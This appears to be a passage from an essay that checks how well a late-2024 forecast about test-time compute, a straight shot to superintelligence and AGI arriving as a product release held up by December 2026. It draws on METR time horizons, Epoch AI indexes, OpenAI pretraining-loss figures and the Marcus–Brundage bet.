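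In his one remark about what would be good for humanity, he welcomed competition over AGI. Many people in AI safety would find that competition less reassuring than he did, because companies in a close race have a reason to cut corners on testing.

Mowshowitz thought public hostility was partly to blame for the mild tone. When Altman said in January 2025 that AI might require "changes to the social contract", one commenter replied that such talk made him reach for his revolver, and the investor Marc Andreessen answered "Absolutely not". Mowshowitz wrote in *AI #101* that reactions like these are why Altman "feels forced to downplay the situation". He feared that they also prevented any realistic public discussion, so governments would eventually have to choose policies in haste during a crisis.

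He was equally worried about people who dismissed the whole subject. In the same issue he quoted Dave Karsten, who kept meeting successful people at Washington parties who had tried ChatGPT when it first came out, been unimpressed and never tried it again. More of them thought AI was all hype than thought America had to beat China to it. They based that opinion on an old chatbot rather than on posts about superintelligence, but a joke about what Ilya saw was unlikely to change their minds.

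## Have the claims held up?

Kilpatrick's post and follow-up made three claims: that scaling test-time compute would keep producing gains, that a lab could increasingly hope to reach superintelligence without selling anything along the way, and that AGI would look like a product release, with competitors soon releasing similar products. By December 2026, the claim about test-time compute had held up well, and so had the one about product releases, if one accepts that AGI has arrived. There is much less evidence for the claim that a lab could reach superintelligence without selling anything first.

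### Did test-time compute keep paying off?

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures progress by the length of the tasks a model can complete. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, runs the model on the same tasks, and fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the time people needed. The model's "time horizon" is the task length at which that chance is 50 per cent. A model with a one-hour horizon fails about half the tasks that take a person an hour. The horizon measures difficulty, and the model may need only minutes.

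The best models had a time horizon of about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., November 2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks. That is nearly five doublings in twenty months, or one about every four months, though the change of tasks makes the comparison rough.

The speed of this improvement is better established than the level. METR treats its human timings as exact, so ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the results with the uncertainty included. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version. The horizons are less certain, because a systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, turning 27 hours into about 12 or 62.

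The research institute Epoch AI found a similar pattern with its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the best score has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models that don't reason at length, so Kilpatrick did pick out an important method early.

The gains are less general than his claims require. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found faster progress on three of four measures, all three concentrated in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check. The fourth, from a test that allows a model only five attempts at working code and no outside tools, showed no acceleration, although Epoch had only about a year of earlier data for comparison. Some of METR's new tasks call for judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows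 AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design evaluations of AI, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful.

Performance on real work is also well below what benchmarks suggest. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons estimated from benchmark scores with data OpenAI and Google had published about AI use inside their own companies. At an 80 per cent success rate, the estimates were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. This is a good reason not to read a 27-hour horizon as three days of an employee's ordinary work, though it doesn't show that test-time compute stopped working.

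### How much of the credit does it deserve?

Reasoning models brought several changes within a few months. Developers let the models compute for longer while answering and used much more reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts. Epoch AI could not cleanly separate the two changes. They also depend on each other, since a model gains little from computing for longer until it has learned to use the time.

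Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, and that much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training.

Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it does so. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model receives the first three words, and its loss on the last word is the negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to "chocolate". Averaging this over every token in a text gives the overall loss, also called log-perplexity. Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the loss does not depend on reinforcement learning. It also does not depend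 on long answers, so it can reveal progress unrelated to test-time compute.

In November 2026, OpenAI published this figure for 13 of its models. The numbers up to late 2025 fit Kilpatrick's claims very well. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) observes that pretraining barely improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. OpenAI's progress in that period came almost entirely from reasoning and other training after pretraining.

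In 2026 pretraining began to improve quickly again, and test-time compute cannot explain the change. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that OpenAI's loss had fallen by about 0.022 a year until February and by about 0.156 a year since, roughly seven times as fast. The typical probability that a model assigned to the correct next token had been rising by about 2 per cent a year before February and rose by about 17 per cent a year afterwards.

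The jump may partly reflect catching up. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, the recent rate of improvement may not last, but the gains still came from pretraining.

Oddly, the capability indexes show no matching jump. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports a tentative explanation from three METR researchers, who suggest that models also differ in how well they use additional output tokens. Improving at this could raise test scores while the loss hardly changes. On this account, better use of test-time compute is a separate source of progress, and OpenAI has relied on it more in some periods than in others.

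The benefit also seems to have reached companies at different times. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), nostalgebraist finds that OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, while Anthropic's did not double until late 2025. nostalgebraist suspects that training models to reason caused both speed-ups. If so, the method makes a company's progress faster but still steady, which is much less dramatic than a straight shot to superintelligence.

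### Has the straight shot come closer?

Nobody has shown that they have built superintelligence, with or without products, so this claim remains open. Sutskever became less committed to the plan. In his November 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he said SSI might release something first, both because superintelligence could take a long time and to let the world get used to powerful AI while SSI learned how safe and robust its system was. The second reason is striking because SSI had originally said that staying out of the market would protect its safety work.

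Sutskever also doubted the mechanism Kilpatrick had proposed for him. He told Patel that scaling models up another hundredfold would make a difference but wouldn't transform what they could do. He later clarified on X that scaling would keep improving models, but "something important" would still be missing.

SSI's prospects improved in July 2026, when it announced a long-term partnership with Nvidia. Nvidia invested in the company and gave it access to new chips that would increase its computing power about tenfold. Sutskever said SSI had research "worthy of scaling up", and Nvidia had seen some of it before agreeing to the deal. Nvidia's decision to invest is better evidence than a rumour, but Nvidia makes the chips SSI will use, so it has its own reasons to encourage large computing projects.

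The deal partly undercuts Kilpatrick's old objection that a company without products lacks money, since SSI has found a rich backer without any customers. But the deal is not evidence that SSI is close to its goal. The companies gave no date for a superintelligent system, and SSI has released no product that outsiders could use to judge its progress.

Meanwhile, companies that sell products have set the records on Epoch AI's index. Of the 13 reasoning models that Epoch lists as reaching a new high between September 2024 and June 2026, OpenAI made ten, Google DeepMind two and Anthropic one. The list is somewhat unfair to SSI, because Epoch can't test a model that nobody outside the company can use. But the product companies have strong private models too. In September 2026 OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a question about the equations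 of fluid flow, and said it came from an internal model more capable than GPT-6 Astra. A company can evidently keep its best model private while it earns revenue from others, which gives it much of the freedom SSI wanted.

So two years of evidence have not made the straight shot look much more probable than it did in December 2024.

### Did AGI look like a product release?

On one reading, Kilpatrick's forecast about AGI came true in September 2026, when Brockman and Huang declared that AGI was here. Brockman also said the release of GPT-6 Astra began "the AGI era" and that people might look back on this period as when AGI was created. If they were right, AGI came as a new version of a commercial model, and its arrival was so unlike a single historic moment that Brockman, the president of the company that made the model, was unsure how people would later date it.

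It is hard to settle whether they were right without an agreed test for AGI. AGI Society compared Astra with tests that researchers had proposed over several decades. Its strongest evidence came from ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive environments that a model must learn to handle without instructions. Astra scored 62.7 per cent in the standard setup and 99.9 per cent in one that preserved its reasoning between requests. It needed fewer actions than the median person on 96 per cent of the levels. But ARC Prize, which runs the test, warns that even a near-perfect score does not prove that a model is AGI.

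AGI Society also found that nobody had directly tested Astra on some of the other abilities that researchers consider part of general intelligence. The Navier–Stokes work does not settle the question either, because a different model produced the proposed proof and Astra only helped to formalise and check it. Astra was extremely capable, but Brockman's verdict remained a personal judgment.

The prediction of close rivals is easier to check. In November 2026 Epoch AI gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a record 174 points on its index, against 169 for GPT-6 Astra, which was about two months old. Later that month, in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Epoch reported that OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied Fable 5.2. If Brockman's view is right, then AGI had a serious competitor within about two months.

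Close races had been common before that. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.7 in April 2026 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 in June, a difference well within the margin of error. Google's best score on Epoch AI's list up to the end of July was 154.6, almost eight points below Fable 5, or about half a year of progress at the recent rate. The phrase "similar options in the market" described the competition between OpenAI and Anthropic well, but it slightly overstated the position of Google, Kilpatrick's employer, that summer.

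If AGI is still to come, the forecast is untested. Competition among today's models makes close rivals more likely, but a company whose AI could do most of its research might pull ahead of the others.

### Did readers have good reason to believe him?

A forecast can turn out well without having given readers good grounds to believe it at the time. By December 2024, only two reasoning models on Epoch's current list, o1-mini and o1, had set records, which was too few to establish a reliable trend. OpenAI's published results for o1 and o3 were a reasonable basis for optimism about mathematics and programming, but readers had to find them outside Kilpatrick's posts.

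Kilpatrick's claims about test-time compute and close competition over AGI have held up best, but he made them in a follow-up that fewer people saw. The post that spread was about a straight shot to superintelligence, which has the least evidence behind it, and anyone who relied on that post alone would have spent two years watching the wrong kind of company.

Readers can assess a forecast about AI much more easily when it includes numbers and a date. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted the longest time horizon that METR would measure on software tasks by the end of the year. Her middle estimate was 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of less than about 15 and a one-in-five chance of more than about 40. In March she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that she had been much too cautious, because a new model had already reached an estimated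 12 hours, though that estimate was very uncertain, with a range from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR's November figure of 27 hours is close to her original estimate, but it comes from different tasks.

### How are the sceptics doing?

Gary Marcus, the critic whose vaguer predictions Mowshowitz had complained about, made a much clearer one within days of Kilpatrick's post. He bet Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, that AI would be able to do no more than seven of ten listed tasks by the end of 2027. If AI can do eight or more, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity Brundage chooses. Otherwise, Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity Marcus chooses.

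Brundage needed far more confidence than Marcus to accept these 10-to-1 odds. Purely as a gamble, the bet is worthwhile for Brundage only if he thinks the chance of success is above 10 in 11, or about 91 per cent. Marcus could sensibly have accepted it while believing that AI would probably pass, so a win for Marcus would not show that he judged the likely pace of progress correctly.

The judges have not ruled, so the following are estimates of where the tasks stood in December 2026.

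| Task | Apparent position |
|---|---|
| Understand a new film, including its jokes and twists | Probably met |
| Answer searching questions about a new novel | Looks met |
| Write short biographies without inventing facts | Probably met |
| Learn almost any new video game within hours | Probably met |
| Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases | Probably met |
| Reliably write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code for a non-expert | Undecided |
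| Write a book worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, with little or no human help | Undecided |
| Write a screenplay worthy of an Oscar, with little or no human help | Undecided |
| Make a Nobel-worthy scientific discovery, with little or no human help | Undecided |
| Turn written mathematical proofs into a form a computer can check | Looks met |

The evidence for some of these tasks is indirect. ARC-AGI-3 resembles a series of small video games, but doing well on it does not show that a system can master almost any commercial game. Astra's work on the Navier–Stokes proof is impressive evidence for the last task, though the bet asks for arbitrary proofs from the mathematical literature. Whether biographies and legal briefs pass depends largely on how many invented details the judges will tolerate.

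The coding task is undecided because the model must work "reliably" and its code must be "bug-free". METR's headline time horizon is based on a 50% success rate, so it can't settle the question. OpenAI's proposed Navier–Stokes proof may not count as the scientific discovery, because mathematics has no Nobel Prize and the judges may want a discovery that changes how scientists think about the physical world.

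If the six tasks that appear to be met, or probably are, all count, Brundage needs two of the other four. The code and the discovery seem the most likely, since judges could argue for years about whether a book deserves a Pulitzer. When Huang announced that AGI had arrived, Marcus pointed to these ten tasks in reply, and by that standard the announcement was at least premature. But Marcus could still easily lose the bet, which has more than a year to run.
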